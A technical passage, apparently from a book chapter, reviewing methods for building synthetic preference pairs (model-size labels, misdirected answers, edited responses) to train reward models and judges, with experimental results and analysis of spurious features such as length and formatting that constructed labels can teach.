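Five ranked responses contain ten pairs, so the 10,000 generated queries could yield up to 100,000 pairs. Many of those pairs would have the wrong label. Kim and colleagues found that these errors made reward model training unstable, so they filtered the pairs in two ways.

The heuristic filter removes responses with phrases such as "I don't know". It also checks length, keeping a pair if the preferred response is longer than the dispreferred one or longer than $M - S/2$, where $M$ and $S$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of all the responses to that query. If the five responses have 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 characters, the threshold is about 229. A preferred response of 300 characters passes even against one of 500, but a preferred response of 200 passes only against the one of 100. In one discarded pair, a user had asked about the moon. The 13B model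 replied "What would you like to know?", while the lower-ranked 7B model gave a short description.

Kim and colleagues didn't require the preferred response to be longer, because that would have taught the reward model to score length. Their compromise still favours length, because the length rule never removes a pair in which the preferred response is longer and so can only raise the share of such pairs in the data.

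The other filter was a reward model trained on 20,000 pairs of StackExchange answers ranked by user votes. A synthetic pair was kept only if this model's ranking matched its label. ALMoST thus combines labeling by construction with a judge's check. After both filters, 13,687 pairs remained.

### How well the reward model agreed with people

Kim and colleagues tested their reward model on Anthropic's human comparisons for helpfulness. The table also shows how reward models trained on other data scored on the same test.

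| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pairs without the heuristic filter | not given | 55.5% |
| None (length baseline) | none | 59.4% |
| Synthetic pairs without the StackExchange filter | not given | 63.3% |
| StackExchange pairs alone | 25,057 | 63.7% |
| Synthetic pairs with both filters | 13,687 | 65.2% |
| Human labels, single-turn conversations only | 11,738 | 65.2% |
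| Human labels, full set | 43,835 | 71.8% |

The most encouraging comparison for a cold start is with the single-turn human labels, since the synthetic pairs worked about as well as 11,738 human judgements. Kim and colleagues also point out that 65.2% is about 90% of what the full human set achieves. That ratio overstates the result, because guessing gets 50% and counting characters gets 59.4%. The synthetic pairs provide 5.8 of the 12.4 points that the full human set adds to the length baseline.

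Without the heuristic filter, the ranking rule produced a reward model that was less accurate than always choosing the longer response. Training on the StackExchange pairs alone came within 1.5 points of the final result, which suggests that existing web data could have provided much of the reward model's accuracy.

The scores were still useful for selecting responses. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on conversations in which each turn used whichever of four responses the reward model scored highest. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the resulting policy beat Alpaca-7B 54.3% of the time, while a policy trained without this selection beat it 40.0% of the time.

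### The delta learning hypothesis

ALMoST took its best responses from the strongest generator available. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a policy can learn from the quality gap (the "delta") between two responses even when both are worse than its own. Its experiments trained policies with DPO, not separate reward models.

Let $\mu(x, y)$ be the quality of response $y$ to query $x$, and let $M$ now be the policy. The hypothesis is that there are naturally occurring pairs with $\mu(x, y_w) > \mu(x, y_l)$ that meet two conditions:

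1. **Low absolute quality.** The preferred response $y_w$ is no better than what $M$ can already write, so training $M$ to imitate it hurts or at best doesn't help.
2. **Extrapolated gain.** Preference training on the pair improves $M$ beyond the quality of $y_w$.

The claim is only that such pairs exist, which leaves open how common they are. In a first test, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback all responses from models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B or better. Training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the remaining preferred responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it with DPO on the same pairs instead raised the average to 64.5. In a toy version, a policy trained to prefer three bold headings over two wrote far more than three.

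The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented Llama model fine-tuned on instructions but not yet on preferences. The Tülu 3 project had built its preference data by collecting responses from a pool of models with up to 72 billion parameters and having GPT-4o rate them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the queries but replaced the responses and labels. They used Qwen 2.5 3B to generate every preferred response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to generate every dispreferred one, which cut the computation for generating data to about 6% of the original. They also tried two other pairs of models.

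| Preference data | Average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

Qwen 2.5 3B scores 57.5 on these benchmarks, about the same as the starting model, so the best result doesn't come from a clearly weaker teacher. Qwen 2.5 1.5B is clearly weaker, at 45.8, yet preferring its responses still improved the policy by 2.1 points.

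### Model size as a label

The 3B-over-1.5B labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs. When Geng and colleagues relabelled the same responses with GPT-4o and trained again, the policy's average was 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 it reached with labels from model size. For general ability, then, labels from model size worked as well as labels from GPT-4o.

Some qualities don't improve with model size, so size is a poor guide to which response is better in those respects. On tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), Qwen 2.5 1.5B scores 71.1% and the larger 3B model only 57.6%. Training on pairs that prefer the 3B model's response lowered the policy's score on these tests from 90.1% to 74.7%. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1%, so the queries may be part of the cause. A developer who wants a reward model for safety should still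 check which generator is safer before using size to label the pairs.

### How large a gap, and how good a preferred response?

Geng and colleagues built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, to separate the effect of the quality gap from that of the preferred response's quality. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. The policy's benchmark average rose with the gap between the two models' mean ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

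Better preferred responses helped until they were about as good as the policy's own, and after that they added little. With preferred responses from the 3B model, DPO gained more than imitation of the 72B model's responses did. (The starting model had already been fine-tuned on text from strong sources, so it may have had little left to gain from imitation.)

Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the policy worse. In both, even the dispreferred responses were much better than what the policy could write. Geng and colleagues suspect that lowering the probability of these responses made the policy unlearn good behaviour.

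In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a less uniform plateau for reasoning models. They trained Nemotron-8B on preference pairs for maths problems, taking every dispreferred response from the same 3B model and the preferred responses from models of 4B to 49B. Using a stronger model for the preferred responses made little difference to the policy's maths scores but steadily improved its results in science and code, which weren't in the training data. They also report that pairs from a 7B and a 3B model, whose answers weren't checked, improved the policy about as much as DeepSeek-R1 responses sorted into correct and incorrect.

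### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a vector $\theta$ in $d$ dimensions that labels an input $x$ as 1 if $\langle\theta, x\rangle \ge 0$ and as 0 otherwise. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and a perfect model $\theta^*$ gives the true labels. A model's accuracy then depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. A student with 80% accuracy is 36° away, and teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° away.

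Training makes the stronger teacher's label more probable and the weaker teacher's label less probable. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. Averaged over all inputs, it moves in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_+}{\lVert\theta_+\rVert} - \frac{\theta_-}{\lVert\theta_-\rVert},$$

where $\theta_+$ is the stronger teacher and $\theta_-$ the weaker one. The part of $v$ that points towards $\theta^*$ is $\cos 54° - \cos 72° \approx 0.28$. It is positive because the first teacher is better than the second, even though both are worse than the student.

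The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. These do the most harm when they point the same way as the student's own errors, which is unlikely in a space with many dimensions because two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. With these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of teachers improve the student. Training has to stop in time, because a student that keeps moving along $v$ eventually takes on the teachers' errors.

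The proof's weak point is its assumption that the teachers are unrelated. It draws them at random from all models with the given accuracies, whereas real language models learn from much of the same web text and share many mistakes. The proof therefore shows how two weak teachers can help, but not that a particular pair of language models will.

### Use in released models

Developers adopted the method quickly. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without written reasoning. For the reasoning mode, the preferred responses came from Qwen3-32B and the dispreferred ones from Qwen3-0.6B. Hugging Face trained the model on these pairs with a variant of DPO that it found more stable.

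The Allen Institute for AI used the same two generators on 200,000 queries for the reasoning models described in *Olmo 3* (2025). Training the model further to imitate Qwen3-32B's reasoning had made it worse, but the same kind of text became useful again when paired with much weaker responses. For the 32B model, DPO raised the score on the AIME 2025 maths competition from 66.2 to 70.7 and on LiveCodeBench from 75.8 to 81.9. It lowered the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, from 83.9 to 80.6.

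*Olmo 3* used this method partly because few models with open reasoning traces existed, which left no varied pool of responses for a judge to rate. Such a pool was available for the version without reasoning, so *Olmo 3* combined pairs labelled by model size with pairs labelled by a judge, and reports that the two kinds complement each other. According to the RLHF Book's lecture slides, *from research to practice*, the judge's pool also deliberately included weak models, and the worst response was used as the dispreferred one.

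The same pairs can fail in another training setup. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing the Olmo 3 reasoning pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only part of its network on each token. At first, DPO made the model less accurate. The developers fixed this by switching off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the parts of the network. An ordinary model trained on the same recipe did not lose accuracy.

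### When one pair of models writes everything

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) cast the most doubt on this approach so far in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a public preference dataset with responses from many models and labels from a judge, and regenerated all the responses with one larger and one smaller model. Training on the original data improved all six policies they tested. When Qwen3-4B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, three policies got worse and the others gained much less or nothing. A seventh policy, the 1B OLMo 2 model for which the dataset was designed, gained 4.8 points from the original data but lost an average of 0.1 points across several versions that each used a single pair of generators.

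Their explanation is that a fixed pair of generators turns every difference in habit into a clue to the label. Take a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points, and let $p_+$ and $p_-$ be the shares of responses in which the stronger and the weaker model use it. If the two write independently, a rule that looks only at this feature predicts the label with accuracy

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_+ - p_-\rvert.$$

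If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, the rule "prefer the response with bullet points" is right 70% of the time, with ties broken at random. Generating more pairs doesn't change this.

Length was an even stronger clue. The preferred response was the longer one in 82% of the response pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 55% in the original dataset. Two pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such imbalance, yet they also produced poor policies. For one of them, a classifier given only the formatting of answers to maths problems could separate preferred from dispreferred responses fairly well. Policies trained on single-pair data also learned to tell the two responses apart far more accurately than policies trained on the original data, but improved less on benchmarks. This fits the explanation, but Curci and colleagues didn't remove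 the formatting differences and train again, so they haven't shown that those differences caused the poor results.

Their findings don't quite contradict those of Geng and colleagues, because they didn't test the same pair, in which Qwen 2.5 3B's responses were preferred over the 1.5B model's. The preferred responses in Geng and colleagues' dataset were shorter on average, 709 tokens against 777, probably because the 1.5B model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the limit. Whether the method works may therefore depend on which two models generate the responses, and nobody can reliably predict which pairs will work.

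Using more generators helps somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and drew each pair from two different tiers. A model in the middle tier writes the preferred response in some pairs and the dispreferred one in others, so its habits are less predictive of the label. For three of four policies, this gave a better average than single pairs of models did, but still well below the average with judge-labelled data.

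Pooling several fixed pairs may not be enough. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B did worse after training on a mixture of pairs from several model families than after training on the best single pair. The mixture still always preferred the larger model of each family. Sun and colleagues got better results by training on each family separately and then merging the weight changes. With three families, this improved reasoning scores by 6.8 points, 2.1 more than the best single pair.

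### What carries over to a separate reward model

All of these experiments except ALMoST trained policies directly, but some of the findings concern only the data, so they also apply to reward models. A reward model would learn from the same labels, about 80% of which agree with GPT-4o when Qwen 2.5 3B's response is labeled better than Qwen 2.5 1.5B's. It could also learn the same shortcuts. On the Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B pairs, a reward model that measured only length would get 82% of the labels right, and it would also look accurate on held-out pairs from the same two generators.

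The benchmark gains are much weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-8B on four sets of pairs from one generator, one set for each combination of right and wrong answers. Its maths score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% with every set, including the one in which every preferred answer was wrong and every dispreferred answer was right. A policy can evidently gain from such pairs for reasons unrelated to correctness, but a reward model trained on that set would be taught to score wrong answers above right ones.

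A policy also starts with abilities that a small update can improve, while a reward model has to learn its scoring from the pairs. In the logistic-regression example, a student that starts at zero and follows $v$ ends up pointing along $v$. If the errors of the 70% and 60% teachers are unrelated, that direction is right on only about 57% of inputs, worse than either teacher. A real reward model is better off because it is built on a language model that already represents many features of text, but it still has to learn from the pairs which of those features to reward.

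The finding that preferred responses need only match the policy's level may not hold for reward models. If a policy becomes better than both generators, the reward model has to rank responses better than any in its training data. ALMoST doesn't test this, because its policy was trained on text from the same 30B model that wrote the best responses in the reward model's data.

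## Can the worse response be made by editing, or by answering a different question?

Responses written separately, by two models or under two prompts, differ in many ways besides quality. Two other approaches limit these differences. The first uses a good answer to a different query as the dispreferred response. The second edits one response to produce the other.

### A good answer to the wrong query

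Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, had a Mixtral model answer each query normally. In a second prompt, they gave the model the query and its answer, and asked it to write a modified query that was "highly relevant but not semantically identical", then a good answer to the modified query. They used this second answer as the dispreferred response to the original query. For example, if a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, the dispreferred response might be correct advice on getting it out of a wool carpet.

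They also tried telling the model to write a bad answer. The judge scored 75.4% on RewardBench before training, 80.7% after one round on those pairs, and 83.8% after one round on the misdirected answers. Plain bad answers gave almost two thirds of the improvement that misdirected answers did. The remaining 3.1 points suggest that misdirected answers work better, but they aren't decisive, because using Llama instead of Mixtral to write the data changed the score by 2.5 points.

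Wang and colleagues don't explain why misdirected answers work better, but the loss suggests a reason. As with contrasting prompts, training converges to a log ratio of probabilities. Let $\phi(x' \mid x)$ be the probability that the generator changes query $x$ into $x'$. If it answers the modified query as it would any other, the score becomes

$$s(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{x'} \phi(x' \mid x)\, \pi(y \mid x')}.$$

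A response scores high if it is a more likely answer to this query than to similar ones. Politeness, length and formatting are about the same in answers to all of these queries, so they have little effect on the score. A reward model that ignores the query can easily detect a deliberately careless answer, but it has little basis for choosing between two good ones.

The generator's mistakes also cancel out. If it gets the arithmetic wrong as often for $x'$ as for $x$, a model can't learn anything about arithmetic from the pairs. Consistent with this, five rounds of training raised the judge's accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions from 58.9% to 84.2%, but on reasoning questions only from 78.5% to 81.0%. One round on pairs of right and wrong solutions to school maths problems raised reasoning accuracy to 83.0%. The hard chat result also overstates how well the method works, because many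 of those questions come from LLMBar, a test of instruction following in which the bad response often answers a similar but different instruction, as it does in the training pairs.

The label is wrong or arbitrary when the modified query has the same answer as the original. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the "difference in percentage between 16200 and 12000". Both responses calculate 35% in the same steps. One calls it the percentage difference and the other the percentage increase, yet the label marks the first as better.

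### Training a judge on its own reasoning

Wang and colleagues used the pairs to train a judge that reasons in writing and then names the better response, rather than a reward model that outputs a score. They started from Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 20,582 queries that call for reasoning. In each round, the current judge evaluates every pair 15 times. The training set keeps one evaluation whose verdict matches the label, chosen at random, and drops the pair if there is none. Fine-tuning the original Llama model on these evaluations gives the judge for the next round. (Mixtral wrote the evaluations for the first round.)

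RewardBench accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. The same procedure with HelpSteer2, a public set of about 10,000 human annotations, reached 87.0%. An ordinary reward model built on the same Llama model and trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, so the generated pairs worked nearly as well as human labels on this benchmark. They helped much less on MT-Bench, where the judge's agreement with people rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. Since Hu and colleagues' Qwen3-Max judge does slightly better with no such training, the method is now useful mainly to developers who need a smaller judge or have a task that large models judge badly.

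The filter on evaluations is a weak check on the labels. If the judge agrees with a label with probability $p$ on each of the 15 attempts, independently, the pair stays in with probability $1 - (1-p)^{15}$. A pair whose label the judge rejects nine times out of ten therefore has a 79% chance of staying in. The filter selects reasoning that supports the label, whether or not the label is right. In the evaluation kept for the percentage example, the judge found both answers correct and clear, then preferred the first for its "more specific term". Training on text like this teaches a judge to find reasons for arbitrary choices.

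### Choosing the label before the second response

Shen and colleagues' method, RMBoost, makes the second response from the first. After the generator writes one response, RMBoost chooses whether the second should be better or worse. It then gives the generator the query, the first response and a list of aspects, such as relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and asks it to pick a few aspects and write a response that is better or worse on those. A judge can then discard pairs where it disagrees with the intended preference.

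Shen and colleagues expect better data for two reasons. First, judges often make mistakes when they weigh several aspects at once, whereas models are good at making a text worse or better in a specified way. Second, naming several aspects in the prompt produces more varied responses than asking only for a helpful or an unhelpful one.

They connect this to the weights from the first section, which should be close to 1. With contrasting prompts, both responses come from unusual prompts. In RMBoost only the second does, so once the label terms cancel, the weight is

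$$\beta = \frac{P(y_2 \mid x, y_1, l, I)}{P(y_2 \mid x)},$$

where $I$ is the editing instruction. The median weight was indeed closer to 1 than for RLCD. RMBoost's weights also varied more, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign of diversity. But by their own argument, weights far from 1 distort training, so the wider spread is not clearly an advantage.

The judge's check discarded about 25% of RMBoost's pairs but less than 5% of RLCD's. Either more of RMBoost's labels are wrong, or its pairs are closer in quality and harder to judge. The second explanation is plausible for edited text, but the check doesn't show which explanation is right.

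In the main experiments, Google's PaLM 2-L generated pairs for three datasets: QA Feedback (questions with Wikipedia passages), UltraFeedback, and TLDR (summaries of Reddit posts). The table shows accuracy on each dataset's test pairs, averaged over three small reward models (Gemini-Nano-1, Gemini-Nano-2 and PaLM 2-XXS).

| Training pairs | QA Feedback | UltraFeedback | TLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary responses, judge's labels | 57.8% | 71.1% | 67.8% |
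| Best and worst of several responses (West-of-N) | 59.8% | 75.4% | 68.9% |
| RLCD | 60.8% | 77.1% | 70.7% |
| RMBoost | 62.0% | 77.3% | 70.6% |
| The dataset's own labelled pairs | 67.2% | 87.8% | 75.5% |

Both methods that label by construction beat the judge here. RMBoost has no clear lead over RLCD. It was ahead in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, behind in four and tied in one. Almost all the individual accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests each comes from only 256 test pairs. If so, the standard error of each is about 3 points, larger than most of these differences.

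RMBoost did better when Shen and colleagues mixed its generated pairs with the dataset's own, beating RLCD in eight of the nine combinations, by about 1.6 points on average. In this mixed setting, asking only for a "good" or "bad" response instead of naming the aspects lowered Gemini-Nano-1's accuracy on QA Feedback from 68.0% to 63.7%. Skipping the judge's check lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points on any dataset. Using an existing reference answer as the preferred response and generating only a worse version improved accuracy on two of the three datasets. This is convenient for a developer who has good example answers but no comparisons.

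To see whether the scores were useful, Shen and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of nine responses from a fine-tuned model. A Gemini-Pro judge, trained on the dataset's own preferences, generally favoured RMBoost's picks over those of the other methods. This comparison tests how well the reward model selects responses, but not what happens when a policy trains against its scores. RMBoost used about 30% more tokens than RLCD, because the second prompt has to include the first response.

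### Improving a draft

Editing can also improve a flawed draft, with the edited version as the preferred response. The dispreferred response is then a model's unedited attempt at a good answer.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, trained a model to make the improvements. They took 18,000 queries with answers from GPT-4 Turbo and fine-tuned the model to turn the policy's answer to each query into GPT-4 Turbo's. This "improver" then rewrote the policy's answers to 50,000 new queries per round. In their method, SynPO, the rewrite is the preferred response and the initial model's answer is the dispreferred one. From the second round on, the improver rewrites answers from the updated policy, so the dispreferred response is no longer the draft it rewrote. SynPO also uses an existing reward model to remove pairs with a small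 difference in score, so it doesn't solve the cold-start problem.

Over four rounds, the length-corrected win rate of a Llama-3-8B policy on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 5.4% to 32.1%. Training on the best and worst of five samples, chosen by the same reward model, raised it to only 14.2%, so rewriting added a lot. But much of the improvement came from GPT-4 Turbo's answers. Fine-tuning the policy on those 18,000 answers, then training it to prefer them to its own outputs, raised the win rate to 24.6%.

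### Changing as little as possible

A SynPO rewrite may share little with the draft. Smaller edits have an advantage that is easy to see in a simple reward model, $r(x, y) = w \cdot f(x, y)$, where $f$ lists features such as length, tone and factual accuracy, and $w$ gives their weights. One step of training on a pair changes the weights in proportion to

$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_l) - r(x, y_w)\big)\,\big(f(x, y_w) - f(x, y_l)\big).$$

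If both responses have the same length and tone, training on the pair changes only the weights for features that the edit altered and leaves the weights for length and tone unchanged.

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SPaR*, tested this with two artificial tasks. In one, a policy had to write a letter a given number of times, in upper or lower case. The dispreferred response always had the wrong number of lowercase letters. When the preferred response was uppercase, the policy quickly learned to write in capitals but made less progress on counting than when both responses were lowercase. In the other task, a story had to begin and end with given sentences. Pairs were useful when the preferred response was the dispreferred story with a missing sentence added, but when it was a different story, training left the policy worse than before. These experiments used DPO, but a reward model trained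 on such pairs would be exposed to the same irrelevant differences.

For real instructions, SPaR has the model search through successive rewrites of a failed response until it judges that one meets every requirement. The failed response and the successful rewrite form the pair. Three rounds raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average on IFEval from 77.9% to 81.8%. But the model was too generous in judging its own rewrites. On a test set, it judged that 90.5% of them followed the instruction, while GPT-4o judged that 79.0% did.

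*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger model to make the edits. Its method, CLAIR, prompts GPT-4 Turbo to improve an answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct while changing as little as possible. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but it also added a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital", which the correction didn't need.

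The next table compares CLAIR with two other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 queries. It shows the gains for the best of 18 checkpoints of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Unlike DPO, the APO-zero loss explicitly raises the preferred response's probability and lowers the other's.

| Pairs | Shared tokens | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
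|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's edit preferred to Llama's answer (CLAIR) | 43% | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Two Llama answers, GPT-4 Turbo's labels | 39% | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer preferred to Llama's | 24% | −5.00 | −1.70 |

The first and last rows give the clearest comparison, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferred response in both. The policy improved when GPT-4 Turbo edited Llama's answer and got worse when it wrote a new one. The advantage of editing over using a judge's labels is less certain. It disappears with DPO, shrinks to 0.6 points on a later version of the benchmark, and reverses on AlpacaEval 2.0. CLAIR's edits were also far from minimal, since an answer and its revision shared only slightly more tokens than two independent Llama answers did.

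The effect of the training objective may not apply to reward models, which don't assign probabilities to responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that irrelevant differences could also mislead a reward model, but they trained only policies. A reward model may also learn to recognise edited text if the edited response is always the preferred one, as it is in CLAIR, SPaR and SynPO. RMBoost reduces this risk because some of its edits improve the response and others make it worse.

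### The methods on one query

Suppose the preferred response in the wine stain example is "Blot the stain, apply salt, rinse with cold water, and keep the shirt out of the dryer until the stain is gone." These invented examples show the worse response each method might produce.

| Method | Dispreferred response | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | "Just wash it." | Short and careless |
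| Weaker model | "Soak the shirt in warm soapy water, then wash and dry it as usual." | Natural mistakes and the weaker model's habits |
| Self-Taught Evaluators | "Blot the carpet, dab on cold water with a little wool detergent, and press it dry with a towel." | Wrong object |
| RMBoost, worse on completeness | "Blot the stain, apply salt and rinse with cold water." | No warning about the dryer |
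| SynPO | "Red wine is hard to remove. Try salt or a stain remover, then wash the shirt." | Vaguer than the rewrite |
| Minimal edit (CLAIR, SPaR) | "Blot the stain, apply salt, rinse with cold water, and put the shirt in the dryer until the stain is gone." | One wrong instruction |

A reward model could label the first pair by length alone. Labeling the pair with the carpet answer requires comparing the response with the query. For the minimal edit, both labeling and generating the pair require knowledge that a dryer's heat can set the stain. Almost any model can write a careless answer on request, but a model that is wrong about dryers could make a good draft worse while trying to correct it, producing a pair with the label reversed.

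### Judges that reason

Since 2025, researchers have used such pairs mostly to train judges that reason at length. The pairs suit this because the way they are made determines which response is labelled better, so each verdict can be marked right or wrong, like an answer to a maths problem.

*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined about 17,600 pairs from Self-Taught Evaluators with about 4,100 pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions. Its judge, EvalPlanner, first writes an evaluation plan from the query alone, then applies it to the two responses. For each pair, the judge writes several plans and carries each out several times. DPO then trains it to prefer reasoning that led to a verdict matching the pair's label over reasoning that didn't.

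On RewardBench, this raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 84.0% to 93.9%, and 5,000 pairs were enough for 92.3%. In a smaller experiment with 2,500 maths queries, training the judge to give only a verdict raised its score from 84.0% to 86.2%, while training it to reason as well raised it to 90.5%. An ordinary reward model is more like the verdict-only judge, which suggests that it would gain much less from these pairs.

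Saha and colleagues also found that Self-Taught Evaluators didn't improve results on every benchmark. On JudgeBench, which uses hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, it scored 48.3%, slightly below the 50.3% of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct without further training. (A verdict counts only if it is correct with the responses shown in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%.) EvalPlanner reached only 50.9% when it started from the same Llama model.

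*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a judge on essentially the same 22,000 pairs. The judge earns a reward only when it picks the response labelled as better in both orders, which discourages it from favouring a position. The table compares 70B judges built on Llama-3.3. The last two columns come from Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has separate tests for picking correct answers and for predicting the choices of Chatbot Arena users.

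| Judge | RewardBench | Correct answers | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, untrained | 85.4% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| EvalPlanner | 93.8% | 70.2% | 65.6% |
| J1 | 93.3% | 72.9% | 66.3% |

Training made the judges much better at recognising correct answers but barely changed how well they predicted human preferences. This is consistent with how the pairs were made. The worse response either contains a wrong solution or answers the wrong query, so the pairs don't show which of two acceptable answers people prefer. However, an 8B version of J1 did get better at predicting human preferences, from 56.4% to 60.3%, so the pairs may give a small model abilities that a 70B model already has.

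Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a version that reads one response at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. They rewarded it when it gave the preferred response in a pair the higher score. This version works as a reward model, though it writes out its reasoning before scoring, and training it requires no labels beyond the constructed ones.

For fiction, where quality is largely a matter of taste, *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) relied on human labels and model judges instead. It started with over 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared, then added pairs on which several large models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all preferred the same story regardless of which came first. Its 32B reasoning judge matched the screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 54.1% for an ordinary reward model of the same size. Gemini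 and Claude matched them on only 60.0% and 62.0%, so even unanimous labels from such models may be a poor guide to what screenwriters prefer.

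## What does the reward model learn besides quality?

A constructed label records which prompt or model produced a response, or whether it is the original or the edited version. Training on these labels teaches a reward model to tell the two sources apart. It follows from the Bradley-Terry loss that the model's score measures quality only if quality is the only difference between the sources.

### The score is a log ratio

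When preferred and dispreferred responses are generated independently by two sources, such as two contrasting prompts, the best score for a response $y$ to query $x$ is the log ratio of its probabilities under the two sources, $\log \frac{P_+(y \mid x)}{P_-(y \mid x)}$. Here $P_+(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the source of preferred responses answers $x$ with $y$, and $P_-(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the source of dispreferred responses.

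For any two responses $a$ and $b$, let $q$ be the share of their pairs in which $a$ has the better label, and let $d = r(x,a) - r(x,b)$. The average loss on these pairs is $-q \log \sigma(d) - (1-q)\log(1-\sigma(d))$. Its derivative is $\sigma(d) - q$, so the loss is lowest when

$$d = \log \frac{q}{1-q} = \log \frac{P_+(a \mid x)\,P_-(b \mid x)}{P_+(b \mid x)\,P_-(a \mid x)}.$$

The right-hand side splits into one term for $a$ and one for $b$, so a single scoring function minimises the loss on every pair at once:

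$$r(x,y) = \log P_+(y \mid x) - \log P_-(y \mid x) + c(x).$$

The constant $c(x)$ cancels in every comparison. The score given earlier for answers to modified queries is another case of this formula. Edited pairs don't fit the formula exactly, because one response depends on the other, but the loss still rewards whatever distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

The formula for the score doesn't include quality. The score would equal quality if $P_+$ were proportional to $P_-$ times $e^{\text{quality}}$. The better source would then write the same texts as the worse one, but with more probability on the good ones, and the probabilities of any two equally good texts would change by the same factor. No prompt or larger model changes the probabilities in exactly this way.

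The lowest achievable loss doesn't depend on quality either. It is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ when the two sources write identically, and close to zero when almost no response could have come from both. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses and the policy wrote the dispreferred ones, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could easily separate the two sides. The resulting policies did about as well as others on general benchmarks, but they were less safe than policies trained on pairs of their own responses, ranked by an existing reward model. This shows that a very low loss can accompany a poor result, but it doesn't prove that the shortcut made the policies less safe, because the two datasets differ in more than how easy they are to separate.

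Lee and colleagues distinguish the difference in capability between two generators from the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair, and note that the difference in quality can vary enormously across pairs from the same generators. A constructed label depends only on which generator wrote each response, so it doesn't indicate to the reward model when a pair is unusual.

### What each feature is worth

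If a response's features are independent within each source, the log ratio is a sum with one term per feature. In the earlier example, two models use bullet points in 70% and 30% of their responses. We can also assume that the stronger model answers correctly 80% of the time and the weaker one 60%.

| Feature | Stronger model | Weaker model | Score if present | Score if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
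| Correct answer | 80% | 60% | +0.29 | −0.69 |
| Bullet points | 70% | 30% | +0.85 | −0.85 |

The reward model adds 0.98 points for a correct answer and 1.69 for bullet points. A wrong answer with bullet points scores 0.15, while a correct one without them scores −0.56, so the reward model predicts that people would choose the wrong answer 67% of the time. This happens even though the stronger model is better in this example and the reward model's loss has been perfectly minimised.

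Because the formula is conditional on the query, a feature can matter even if both sources use it equally often overall. Curci and colleagues point out that differences in separate domains can cancel in the average. The stronger model might use headings in 80% of its maths answers and 40% of its coding answers, while the weaker model uses them in 40% of its maths answers and 80% of its coding answers. With equal numbers of maths and coding queries, both models use headings 60% of the time. But a reward model takes the query as input, so it can learn to prefer headings in maths and no headings in code, which gets 70% of the labels right.

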